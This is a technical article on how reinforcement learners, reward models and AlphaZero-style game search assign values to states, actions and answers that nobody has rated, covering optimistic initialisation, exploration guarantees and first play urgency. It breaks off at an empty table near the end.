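# What value learned systems assign to states and actions nobody has rated

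## Ratings, rewards and learned values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numbers that grade what it has done. The grades may come from a game's score, an automatic checker or people who compare answers, but they never cover every state and action. A robot can make movements it has not tried, and a language model can write far more answers than anyone will read. A state, action or answer is *unrated* when the system has received no reward, label or human comparison for it. The system must still choose, so it uses some number, called the *default value*, in place of the missing rating. A designer may pick this number, or it may be a by-product of the learning method.

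### States, returns and the Q-learning update

The usual vocabulary is that of Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. A *state* is whatever information the learner has about its surroundings at a given moment, and an *action* is one of the choices open to it there. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. After every action the environment returns a *reward*, a single number. The learner's aim is a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on. In a task that never ends this sum could be infinite, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

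G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A default value of 1 in such a task is therefore only a tenth of a good action's value, even though it equals the reward for a single step.

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines the *Q-value* of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), as the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An action that brings no immediate reward may still have a high value because it leads to good states.

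The learner has to estimate the Q-values. When there is only one state and each action yields a reward, the natural estimate for an action is the average of the rewards it has produced so far. For an action nobody has taken, that average is zero divided by zero, so Sutton and Barto use "some default value, such as 0" instead. In their noughts-and-crosses example, they start every undecided board at 0.5, a guess that the chances of winning are even.

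With many states the learner needs a rule that passes value backwards from later states to earlier ones. The best-known rule is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. The system takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in state s′, and then adjusts one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. The bracket is the difference between that target and the old estimate, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate. Since the target itself contains an estimate, the method updates one estimate using another, which is called *bootstrapping*. With suitable step sizes, Q-learning converges to the correct values, provided that every state-action pair keeps receiving updates.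 This guarantee does not cover pairs that the system has stopped trying or never tried.

### Two buttons

In a simple example, a machine has two buttons. Button A has a rating of 0.5 and button B has no rating. A *greedy* system, which takes the action with the highest estimate, will press B if we assign it a value of 1, but never if we assign it 0.

A greedy system picks the option with the highest value, so the effect of a default value depends only on how it ranks against the values of the rated options. If the best rated button has a value of 0.5, a default of 0.51 gets an unrated button its first press just as a default of 1 would. A default of zero discourages trying new buttons on a machine where every button gives a positive reward, but it encourages trying new paths in a maze where every step loses a point, because each path the system has tried then looks worse than the ones it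 hasn't.

Suppose the machine is behind a door, and opening the door gives no reward but leads to the two buttons. With γ = 0.9, the Q-learning target for opening the door is 0.9 times the larger of the two button values, which is 0.9 if the unpressed button's default value is 1 and 0.45 if it is 0. Even if the system has opened the door a thousand times, its estimate for doing so still depends on that default, because bootstrapping computes an action's value from the estimated values of the actions that follow it.

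### Where ratings go missing

Button B has no recorded reward because nobody has pressed it. Similarly, a system that has never visited a state has no record of what happens there or what reward it gives. If the system can explore, it can visit the state and find out. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning guarantees, Steier (2025) distinguishes learners that explore to improve their own coverage from learners that rely on data somebody else collected and cannot improve its coverage.

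A record can also contain the state s, the action a and the next state s′ but no reward. This happens whenever people collect data before deciding what the data are for. Steier describes a deliberate version, *reward-free exploration*, in which an agent first builds a dataset that covers the environment and only later receives a reward function to plan with. For a table of states, this preparation multiplies the data required by roughly the number of states. Further exploration can't fill in the missing rewards, because they require a judgement.

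Much of the training of language models uses human comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. An answer is unrated if nobody has compared it with another. Even a rated answer has only a record of wins and losses, and turning that record into scores requires another model.

### Tables and networks

The value a system assigns to an unrated state-action pair depends on how it stores its estimates. In a table, each pair has its own cell, and an update changes only that cell. The lecture notes *Q-Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) derive this from the general update for adjustable functions. In a table, the gradient is 1 for the pair just tried and 0 for every other pair. A cell that has never been updated therefore keeps exactly its starting value, so whoever set that value knows what the table assigns to every unrated pair.

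When there are too many states to list in a table, a system has to compute its estimates from a smaller set of shared parameters. In a simple example, Sutton and Barto divide a row of 1,000 states into ten groups of 100 and store one number per group, so training on one state changes the estimate for the other 99 in its group. Their learner starts in the middle of the row and visits state 100 more than three times as often as state 1. The number the two states share ends up closer to the true value of state 100, so state 1 gets an estimate that mostly reflects the states in its group that the learner visits more often.

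A neural network also shares parameters across inputs, but nobody chooses which inputs are grouped together, and it is hard to foresee how much an update on one input will change the output for others. For inputs unlike its training data, the network's output is an extrapolation, and training may have moved it far from its initial value before the system meets such an input. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, warn that without enough data near a state-action pair, the estimate for it may be arbitrarily bad. An ordinary network also returns a number for every input without indicating which numbers are guesses, whereas a programmer can mark a table's empty cells as empty.

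### Scores from comparisons

A *reward model* is a network trained on human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Comparisons are popular because judging two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) applies the older term "state" to the prompt and "action" to the whole answer. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. The reward model produces a score for any text, including text unlike anything the annotators saw.

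The link between scores and human choices is normally the Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Zero could therefore be at the top or the bottom of a model's range, and there is no natural neutral score for an answer that nobody has compared.

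The *reference policy* is the model that this stage of training starts from and keeps the trained model close to. It is typically a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. It assigns a probability to every possible answer before any comparisons are made, so it provides information about unrated answers that the comparisons do not.

The *KL penalty* is the charge that keeps training near this starting point. Its name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training maximises the average score minus τ times the divergence from the reference policy, where τ sets the price of moving away. As Liu and colleagues set out, the best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

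p(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The penalty limits the effect of moderate scoring errors on rare answers, but not the effect of large ones. Suppose τ = 1 and the reference policy gives an answer a probability of one in a million. If its score is mistakenly five points above all the others, its probability rises only to about one in 6,700. If the mistaken lead is 14 points, its probability rises above one half.

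### Policies that store no values

Sutton and Barto point out that a system can also learn to act without estimating values. Evolutionary methods, for instance, keep the policies that earned the most reward and vary them. Such a policy has no explicit value for an untried action, so its default for that action is the probability of choosing it.

Much current training of language models on checkable tasks such as mathematics and code works this way. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) describes the usual recipe, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, and a KL penalty keeps the model near the reference policy. Variety comes from repeated sampling, and no rule seeks out uncertain answers. An answer's probability therefore determines how likely it is to be rated. An answer with a probability of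 one in a thousand appears in about 0.8% of batches of eight samples.

This default also changes while other answers are being rated. A language model writes in *tokens*, pieces of words, and turns a raw score for each token, its *logit*, into a probability. In the derivation in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), rewarding a sampled token lowers the logits of all other tokens, and penalising it raises them. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that the increase is proportional to each token's current probability, so the logit of an alternative at 60% rises twice as much as that of one at 30%, and the logit of a very rare one barely rises. Training can still lift a rare answer from negligible to observable probability, as *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes, without changing which answers were possible in principle.

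### Which errors get corrected

In the two-button example, suppose the system can press either button, the blank entry for B starts at 1, and B really pays 0.2. With a step size of 0.5 and no future rewards to consider, the first press of B lowers its estimate to 0.6 and the second lowers it to 0.4. A now has the higher estimate, so the system returns to it after two poor presses. The estimate for B is still wrong, at 0.4 instead of 0.2, but the error no longer affects the choice.

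If the blank holds 0 and B really gives a reward of 0.9, the greedy system keeps pressing A for 0.5. It never tries B, so it never finds out that the zero is wrong, and it loses 0.4 on every press. Van Roy gives nearly the same example, in which one action gives a reward of 1 but starts at an estimate of −1, while another gives 0 and starts at the correct estimate of 0. The greedy system never tries the better action.

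When a system overestimates an action's value, it tries the action and corrects the estimate, but it doesn't try actions it underestimates, so those errors remain. This is the main argument for *optimistic initialisation*, which starts every value at or above the best achievable.

Bad luck can also cause underestimates, even when the default value does not. Sutton and Barto ran a greedy learner on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten actions each. It found the best action in only about a third of them. In the rest, its first samples of that action were disappointing and, because it was greedy, it never tried the action again. It therefore earned a reward of about 1 per step, when roughly 1.55 was possible. A version that chose at random a tenth of the time usually found the best action, but took it at most 91% of the time.

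In *offline reinforcement learning* the system learns a policy from a fixed dataset without trying anything new, and the asymmetry disappears. If the log contains only presses of A, every other action keeps its starting value, whether 1 or 0, however long training runs. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that tabular Q-learning on a fixed batch converges to the exact solution of an altered problem, in which every untried action ends the episode and gives its own starting value as the reward.

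They also tested the difference with neural networks. Two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot from identical data, but only the first chose the actions that produced the data. The second did markedly worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first's stayed stable. When the first agent acted on a mistaken estimate, the result became part of the data.

When a learned system extrapolates beyond its data, it may estimate values too high or too low, and neither error corrects itself if the dataset is fixed. Overestimates do more damage, because a system that takes the maximum over its estimates will keep selecting them. Methods based on *pessimism*, such as conservative Q-learning, address this by lowering the estimated value of states and actions that the data support poorly.

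A language model trained against a reward model can write new answers without limit, so training steers it toward answers that the reward model scores too high, just as a high default value steers a system that is free to explore toward actions nobody has rated. But those scores stay the same unless people compare the new answers and someone retrains the reward model on the results.

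## Optimistic starting values

Optimistic initialisation makes a greedy learner explore without randomness. Rewards below an action's estimate lower that estimate until another action has the highest one, and exploration ends when the estimates of the worse actions have fallen below the best action's true value.

### Starting at 0 and starting at 2

*Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with one state and two actions. Going left gives a reward of 0.1 and going right gives a reward of 1. Suppose both estimates start at 0 and the step size is 0.5. The first choice is a tie, and if the learner happens to go left, its estimate for left rises to 0.05 while its estimate for right stays at 0. Every later try moves the left estimate closer to 0.1, so the learner never goes right. Half of all such learners get stuck this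 way and receive 0.9 less reward than they could on every step from then on.

If both estimates start at 2, the same unlucky first choice does no lasting damage:

| Try | Action | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | left | 1.05 | 2 |
| 2 | right | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| 3 | right | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 4 | right | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| 5 | right | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 6 | right | 1.05 | 1.03 |
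| 7 | left | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| 8 | right | 0.58 | 1.02 |

After the sixth try, the estimate for right has fallen to 1.03, just below the 1.05 for left, so the learner goes left once more. It earns 0.9 less than it would have by going right, and the left estimate drops to 0.58. The right estimate approaches 1 but never falls below it, so the learner goes right every time from then on.

In this example, any starting value above 0.1 would have worked. But suppose a third action pays 0.7 and all the estimates start at 0.5. If the learner tries the third action first, that action's estimate rises to 0.6, and the learner never tries the other two. Starting every estimate at or above the best achievable value prevents this. With rewards of at most 1 per step, that value can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99.

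### Noisy rewards

A high starting value also protects against unlucky first samples. The field's standard textbook shows this with a test on the same 2,000 ten-action problems in which a plain greedy learner usually missed the best action. The true values in these problems come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so a starting value of +5 is far above almost all of them. With a step size of 0.1, a first reward of −1 lowers an estimate from 5 to 4.4, and a first reward of +1 lowers it to 4.6. Because the difference is small, the learner soon tries the unlucky action again.

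The optimistic learner was compared with an *ε-greedy* learner that started with values of 0 and chose at random a tenth of the time. The optimistic learner did worse at first, because it was still trying the bad actions, and better later, because its exploration died out while the other learner kept choosing at random. Its early results also jumped up and down. It tried each action once in the first ten steps, and on the eleventh it returned to whichever had given the best first reward, which was often the best action. That second try lowered the action's estimate again, so the learner moved on to a worse one.

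### How high the start must be

Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, proved that greedy Q-learning with a high start ends up close to the best policy, and their proof shows how high the start has to be. Let Vmax be the largest possible return, Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the largest reward. Starting at Vmax itself leaves no margin for bad luck, because a few poor samples could push a good action's estimate below that of a worse one. They therefore set

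Q₀ = Vmax / [(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_T)]

where α₁ to α_T are the step sizes of an action's first T updates. Each update shrinks the share of the starting value that remains in the estimate, and the denominator is the share left after T of them. So for its first T tries an action's estimate cannot fall below Vmax, however poor its rewards. The number T has to be large enough for the samples to average out, and it grows as the permitted error shrinks.

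These starting values are very large. With a constant step size of 0.5, for example, an estimate has to start at 1,024 times Vmax to stay at or above Vmax for ten tries. The theorem requires step sizes that shrink over time, so this example only illustrates the scale.

With such starting values, the greedy policy eventually becomes near-optimal and stays so, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum and that the learner can reach every state from every other state.

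### R-MAX and the imaginary state

In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) gave a guarantee with a time limit. Their algorithm, R-MAX, learns a model of the reward for each action in each state and how often that action leads to each next state, then plans with this model. A state-action pair counts as unknown until the agent has tried it a set number of times. In the model, every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximal reward at every step and has no exit. A plan that reaches an unknown pair is therefore predicted to receive the maximal reward from then on, so the agent will cross many familiar states to get there. Once the agent has tried the pair often enough, it replaces the imaginary transition with the frequencies it has observed and plans again.

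The proof relies on what Brafman and Tennenholtz call the "implicit explore or exploit" lemma. Suppose the agent follows its best plan for T steps. Either its average reward comes within α of the best achievable, or it tries an unknown pair with a probability of at least α/Rmax. The model's estimate for the best real policy is never too low, and its predictions about known pairs are accurate, so if the agent earns much less than predicted, the shortfall must come from unknown pairs. There are finitely many of those, so the agent can fall short only a limited number of times. The lemma holds even against an opponent who tries to stop the agent from learning, because the opponent can do that only by keeping the agent among known pairs, where its predictions are correct.

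With high probability, R-MAX gets within a chosen error of the best average reward after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the inverse of the error and the time T that a good policy needs for its average reward to get close to its long-run value. For ten states, T = 10, rewards up to 1 and an error setting of 0.1, the agent must try a state-action pair 64 billion times before the algorithm counts it as known. The agent must also recognise which state it is in and know the maximal reward in advance. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that an agent could do without the second condition by raising its assumed maximum whenever it receives a reward that large, but they don't prove that this works.

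### UCB-H

R-MAX has to store a model of every transition. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) showed that plain Q-learning can do nearly as well with only a table of values and a count of tries. The task restarts after H steps, the *horizon*, and each reward is between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode is at most H. The paper's algorithm, UCB-H, starts every value at H.

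A counterexample called a combination lock motivates optimistic starting values. At each step in the first half of an episode, one action keeps the learner on the right path and every other action throws it off until the episode ends. A learner that stays on the path collects a reward at each step of the second half. If the values start at 0, every failed attempt earns 0 and changes nothing in the table, so the learner can find the path only by chance. With two actions and a horizon of H = 40, that takes 20 correct choices in a row, which happens about once in a million episodes. If the values start at H, each failure lowers the estimates for the actions that led to it, and the learner tries something else next time.

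In UCB-H, the first update to each pair erases its starting value of H, because the step size on the t-th try is (H + 1)/(H + t), which equals 1 when t = 1. From then on, the optimism comes from a bonus that the algorithm adds to each observed reward. The bonus is proportional to √(H³/t), so it shrinks with more tries. The step sizes also give most of the weight to roughly the last 1/H of the updates, whereas an ordinary average would give equal weight to the earliest ones, which used inflated estimates of the next state.

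The guarantee concerns *regret*, the reward the best policy would have collected minus what the learner collected. With high probability, the regret of UCB-H is at most of order √(H⁴SAT), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and T is now the total number of steps. Because this bound grows with the square root of T, the bound on the average loss per step halves when the number of steps quadruples. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order √(H²SAT), so UCB-H is within a factor of about H of the optimum. These results assume a finite table and a known horizon.

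### A test on 2048

In the puzzle 2048, the player slides numbered tiles on a four-by-four grid. Equal tiles merge into one of twice the value, and a new tile appears at random after each move. Earlier learning programs for the game always played the move with the highest estimated value and relied on the random tiles for variety. Researchers had also tried random moves, without success. In *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048*, Guei, Chen and Wu (2021) tried high starting values instead.

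Their program estimates a position's value by adding entries from several lookup tables, each of which covers six cells of the grid. The theoretical maximum score is far too high to be a practical starting value, so they used typical average scores as a guide and tested values from 0 to 640,000, divided equally among the tables. Each program trained on 100 million games. The results below all use the same basic learning method and are averages over five runs.

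| Starting value | Average score, four tables | Average score, eight tables | Games reaching a 32,768 tile, eight tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251,920 | 309,208 | 0% |
| 40,000 | 254,784 | 306,438 | 0% |
| 80,000 | 253,393 | 365,364 | 21.2% |
| 160,000 | 244,875 | 369,172 | 22.5% |
| 320,000 | 239,075 | 361,471 | 21.8% |
| 640,000 | 228,032 | 339,492 | 18.1% |

With eight tables, programs whose estimates started at 40,000 or below never built a 32,768 tile, while those that started at 80,000 or above did so in about a fifth of their games. With four tables and this learning method, higher starts brought no clear gain and eventually lowered the score. With a different method, which adapts the step size for each entry, starting four tables at 320,000 raised the average score from 265,481 to 280,281. At 640,000, the estimates had still not settled when training ended.

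The best program of Guei and colleagues also looked several moves ahead and used separate tables for late positions. It averaged 625,377 points, against 592,390 for the same program without the optimistic start. The margin of error on each figure is about 40,000, so this is weak evidence that optimism still helps alongside the other techniques. The best program also trained on 200 million games, while the previous record holder needed about 40 million. A practical advantage of optimism is that the designer sets only one number. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) points out that methods such as ε-greedy need both a rate of exploration and a schedule for reducing it.

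### Why neural networks lose the starting value

In the 2048 program, a pattern of six cells that has never occurred keeps its high starting value. But in a neural network, training on other actions can change the value of an untried one.

A designer can easily make a network's outputs start high by raising the last layer's *bias*, a constant added to every output. But the constant is the same for every input, so when training lowers it to fit a disappointing reward, the outputs for untried actions fall too. Rashid and colleagues demonstrate the problem with ten small networks whose final bias is 3. Before training, all ten are optimistic across the whole range of inputs. After training on the same handful of points, they agree near those points but differ widely elsewhere, depending on their random initial weights. Exploration depends on whether an untried action has a higher value than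 the ones already tried, which nobody can predict after a little training.

Most designers don't set the bias, and the usual ways of initialising a network give outputs near zero. In a task where rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible return, so these starting values are unintentionally pessimistic.

A common remedy adds a novelty bonus, such as β/√N, to the reward for an action the agent has taken N times. The bonus affects an action's estimated value only after the agent has taken that action. In the example with rewards of 0.1 and 1, an agent that starts with estimates of 0 and goes left first receives 0.1 plus the bonus, which raises its estimate for left even further above its estimate for the untried action.

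### Keeping the optimism outside the network

The repair that Rashid and colleagues propose, OPIQ, leaves the network's output as it is and adds a separate term:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and the designer chooses C and M. An untried action gets the full C. With M = 2, the addition falls to a quarter of C after one try and to a hundredth after nine. To guarantee optimism, C should be the largest possible return. In the two-action example, let Q start at 0 with C = 2 and M = 2. If the learner goes left first, the augmented value of left drops to 0.55. The augmented value of right is still 2. It drops to 1 after one try and never falls below 0.97 after that, so the learner doesn't need to try left, the worse action, again.

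The agent has to use Q⁺ both when it chooses an action and when it computes the bootstrapped target for an earlier one. In the example of the machine with two buttons behind a door, if the addition affects only the choice of action, an agent standing in front of the machine will press the untried button, but its estimate for opening the door doesn't reflect that button, so it may never go back. If the addition affects only the target, the agent goes to the machine because of the untried button but then presses the familiar one, which still has the higher ordinary value.

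When rewards are random, the added term is not enough by itself. Suppose that left gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, that right always gives 0.1, and that C = 1 and M = 2. One learner in eight gets 0 from its first three tries of left, which lowers left's augmented value to 1/16. Because this is below 0.1, the learner never tries left again. Rashid and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the added term is insufficient, so OPIQ also keeps a novelty bonus on the rewards.

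For finite tables, OPIQ starting from 0 provably has the same order of regret as UCB-H starting from H if M is at least 1. Smaller values of M add a term to the regret bound that grows as T^(1−M). At M = 0.5 this term grows as the square root of T, like the rest of the bound, but at M = 0.1 it grows as T^0.9, so the bound on average loss per step hardly shrinks. The theorem doesn't extend to neural networks, for which OPIQ has to approximate the counts. In most image-based tasks no two states are identical, so the agent reduces each image to a short code and counts how often that code has occurred. It keeps these counts in a table, where the entry for a new code stays at zero until the code occurs.

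### What the experiments showed

Rashid and colleagues tested OPIQ on three tasks with rare rewards, against several versions of a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. In a corridor of 100 states, the reward was 0.001 at the near end and 1 at the far end. A network with only a novelty bonus did not reliably find the far end. Setting the final bias to 1 helped a great deal, but OPIQ did better. In a maze shown to the agent as an image, with a reward only at the goal, the bias had very little effect, and OPIQ was the only competing method to reach the goal.

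The maze results also show that OPIQ benefits most from using its added term to choose actions. A version that did this but left the term out of the targets reached the goal, while the network with a novelty bonus, which differed only in how it chose actions, did not. Adding the term to the targets as well mainly made the results more consistent between runs.

The third task was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to complete long sequences of moves before scoring. In a quarter of the usual training time, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms, more than any of its competitors, though each method had only four runs. C worked best at 0.1 for choosing actions and 0.01 for the targets, whereas the theory requires 100 at the experiment's discount factor. Such small additions cannot guarantee that an untried action looks better than a familiar one, so the result supports giving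 untried actions some advantage but does not test full optimism.

Two of the competing methods used other signals of novelty. *Random network distillation* rewards the agent for visiting states where one network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network. It did poorly in the maze, where all the images look alike. *Bootstrapped DQN* trains several value networks and adds a different fixed random function to each, so that their estimates differ in unfamiliar states. It also did poorly in the maze but did much better in *Montezuma's Revenge*, though still not as well as OPIQ.

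Other signals can work better than optimistic starting values, even in small worlds, where those values keep their effect. In the grid worlds of *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023), high starting values sped up exploration for two agents that already received a novelty bonus. A third agent received a bonus based on which states tend to come before and after one another. Its values started at 0, and it still explored considerably faster.

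### Slow corrections and unknown scales

*The many faces of optimism* (2008) points out that starting values that are too high take a long time to correct. Bootstrapping makes the correction much slower. With a step size of 0.1 and no future rewards to consider, the error in an estimate falls to a tenth of its original size after 22 tries. If a state's only action gives no reward and leads back to the same state, with γ = 0.99, the target is 99% of the current estimate. Each try then lowers the estimate by only 0.1%, so the same tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 tries.

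A designer has to know roughly how large the rewards are to avoid setting starting values far too high. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) proposes shifting and rescaling the rewards so that a starting value of 0 is optimistic. The aim was to use one method for many video games whose scores differ widely in scale. In a neural network, this method has the same weakness as a high bias. When Rashid and colleagues subtracted a constant from every reward in the corridor task, no setting of the constant led the agent to the far end.

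### Exploration that happens only once

The effect of a high starting value fades as the learner updates its estimates. Suppose that in the two-action example the left action begins to give a reward of 3 after the learner has settled on the right one. Its estimate for left stays at 0.58, so it never tries left again and never detects the change. The addition in OPIQ has the same limitation, because the count of tries never goes down.

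Even-Dar and Mansour describe an alternative, *incremental Q-learning*, that keeps exploring. Each action has a bonus that grows whenever the learner passes it over and returns to zero when the learner takes it, so the learner eventually tries every action again without choosing at random. The bonus grows more slowly the more often the action has been tried, so the share of time the learner spends on worse actions approaches zero. This is efficient if the environment stays the same, but the learner would notice a late change only after a long delay.

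### When one try does lasting harm

An optimistic learner tries an action because it has no information about it, and an untried action that would destroy the learner starts with the same high value as one that would earn it a large reward. If a state has ten untried actions and one is fatal, a greedy learner with high enough starting values will keep trying new actions until it takes the fatal one. It can't use the low estimate it would learn from that mistake, because it has already been destroyed.

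The guarantees exclude this case by assumption. Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss a learner whose first wrong move takes it into a state of very low value. Without prior knowledge it cannot know which move is right, and if it cannot return, it cannot learn by comparing them. They conclude that their results are mainly of interest where every state remains reachable from every other, and Even-Dar and Mansour assume the same. In UCB-H's setting, the task restarts after H steps, so a mistake can lose at most one episode's reward. A simulated game meets these conditions because someone can restart it, but a robot at the top of a staircase does not. The robot's designer needs a low default value for untried actions, or prior knowledge about which of them are safe to try.

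## Starting values in game search and in language-model training

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi, needs a value for every move it has not yet tried, and so do the many programs that copy its design. A common method for training language models to reason needs a value for every unfinished answer. Changing these values has made programs lose games they would otherwise have won and has determined whether a language model's training worked, though programmers often treated the values as implementation details.

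### How the search chooses a move

Before each turn, an AlphaZero-style program explores continuations by *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each *simulation* starts at the current position and follows moves down a tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. A neural network then predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. It also gives every legal move a *prior*, its probability of being the best move. The program adds the predicted result to the running average Q of each move on the path, switching the sign at every level because one player's gain is the other's loss. After the last simulation, the program normally plays the move it has visited most.

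On the way down, the program takes the move with the highest score:

Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the move's prior, N is the number of simulations that have chosen a move in this position, n is the number that chose this move, and c is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is largest for moves with a high prior and few simulations. A move's bonus grows while simulations choose other moves in the position.

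When a move has not been tried (n = 0), Q is a default value, which game programmers call the *first play urgency*. The earliest form of this search tried every move once before comparing them, which amounts to an infinitely high default. In the usual account of AlphaZero, as in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), the default is 0, which counts an untried move as a draw on a scale from −1 to +1.

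### A losing position

Suppose c = 1.5 and the search has passed through a losing position 100 times. The best move so far has Q = −0.4, a prior of 0.5 and 60 visits. Its bonus is 1.5 × 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.12, so it scores about −0.28. An untried move with a prior of 0.02 has a bonus of 1.5 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.3. If the program counts the untried move as a draw, the move scores 0.3 and gets the next simulation. If the program counts it as a loss, the move scores −0.7 and isn't tried until about the 480th simulation, assuming the best move keeps its value and 60% of the visits.

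With the draw default, the prior hardly matters here. Even an untried move with a tiny prior scores at least 0, so the search tries every legal move before it returns to the best one. *What the FPU?* (2024) describes a programmer who saw this pattern in five-in-a-row, a game in which moving second is a disadvantage. Whenever the second player was to move, the search visited hundreds of moves only about once each, and the programmer suspected that the default value was the cause.

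In a winning position, the same draw default discourages exploration. If the best move has Q = 0.6 instead of −0.4, an untried move with a prior of 0.02 starts 0.6 behind and is again not tried until after about 480 simulations. With the loss default, it would not be tried until after about 2,900, far more than the 800 simulations per move that programs commonly run in board games. As with the two buttons, the effect of the default depends on how it compares with the values already known.

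Unlike a greedy learner, the search will eventually try any move with a prior above zero, because the bonus grows with √N. But it can run only a limited number of simulations per turn, and these spread over more positions at each level of the tree. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) call the default value for untried moves an "often-overlooked detail". They point out that this default can affect the search however long it runs, because there are always many untried moves deeper in the tree.

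### Two meanings of zero

Czech, Willig and colleagues (2019) built CrazyAra, a program that beat the 2017 world champion four games to one at Crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. In *Learning to Play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse Above World Champion Level*, they report that AlphaZero's default value for untried moves had caused "a lot of misunderstandings and confusion". The original papers described a network with outputs from −1 to +1, but according to Czech and colleagues the default of 0 assumed a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0 is a loss. Anyone who used 0 with the published −1 to +1 range was treating untried moves as draws instead of losses.

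CrazyAra did this at first, and it explored far too many moves when the explored positions had negative values. As a stopgap, its developers made the search discard a move for the rest of the turn if its value was no better than its parent position's and its prior was below 0.1%. CrazyAra used this rule against the world champion. In games with long thinking times, the rule caused a serious problem because the search discarded a move that would have defended against a mating threat.

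The developers then set the default to −1, but once it had found a move with a value well above 0, the search explored far fewer untried ones. To counter this, they replaced the 1 in the bonus's denominator with a number that falls from 1 towards 0.25 as visits accumulate. This eventually quadruples the bonus for an untried move, but it also makes the search shallower.

Even a quadrupled bonus can be too small to make the search try a necessary move. In one of their examples, White has 73 legal moves, and the only one that holds the position has a prior of 0.0000269, which ranks it 53rd. With c = 2.5 and 10,000 simulations, its ordinary bonus is about 0.007, or 0.027 after quadrupling, so with a default of −1 the search would not try it. The move is a check, and CrazyAra has a separate option that raises the priors of unlikely checks by half the prior of the most likely move. *Monte-Carlo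 Graph Search for AlphaZero* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2020) describes a later version of the search that keeps the default of −1 and adds some random exploration to avoid overlooking such moves.

### Defaults that follow the position

A default value computed from the moves already tried is lower in bad positions and higher in good ones. Jacob and colleagues use the plain average of the tried moves' values, counting each move once. They describe this as a naive assumption that all the moves' values come from the same unknown distribution. The method works the same if the game's rewards are shifted or rescaled, so it avoids the confusion over what 0 means.

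The assumption is somewhat optimistic, because the search tries moves with high priors first and the remaining ones are probably worse. To account for this, the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero gives an untried move the average value of the position minus an amount that grows with the total prior of the moves already tried, according to its *Alphazero Primer*.

In *MiniZero*, a framework for training such programs, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) value untried actions differently in Atari video games and in board games. For Atari, where they want more exploration, an untried action gets the average value of the tried ones, or 1 if there are none. For board games, they want to avoid trying every move in turn, so they lower the average by counting one extra, imaginary move that lost. Their formula divides the sum of the tried values by their number plus one, so the imaginary loss counts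 as 0. That is a loss on a scale from 0 to 1, but on a scale from −1 to +1 it is a draw, which raises the default in a losing position instead of lowering it.

The losing position above shows how far these rules differ. Suppose the search has tried four moves, which have values of −0.4, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7 after 60, 20, 12 and 8 visits respectively. An untried move gets the next simulation if it scores above −0.28.

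| Rule for untried moves | Default value | Score with a prior of 0.02 | Prior needed for an immediate try |
|---|---|---|---|
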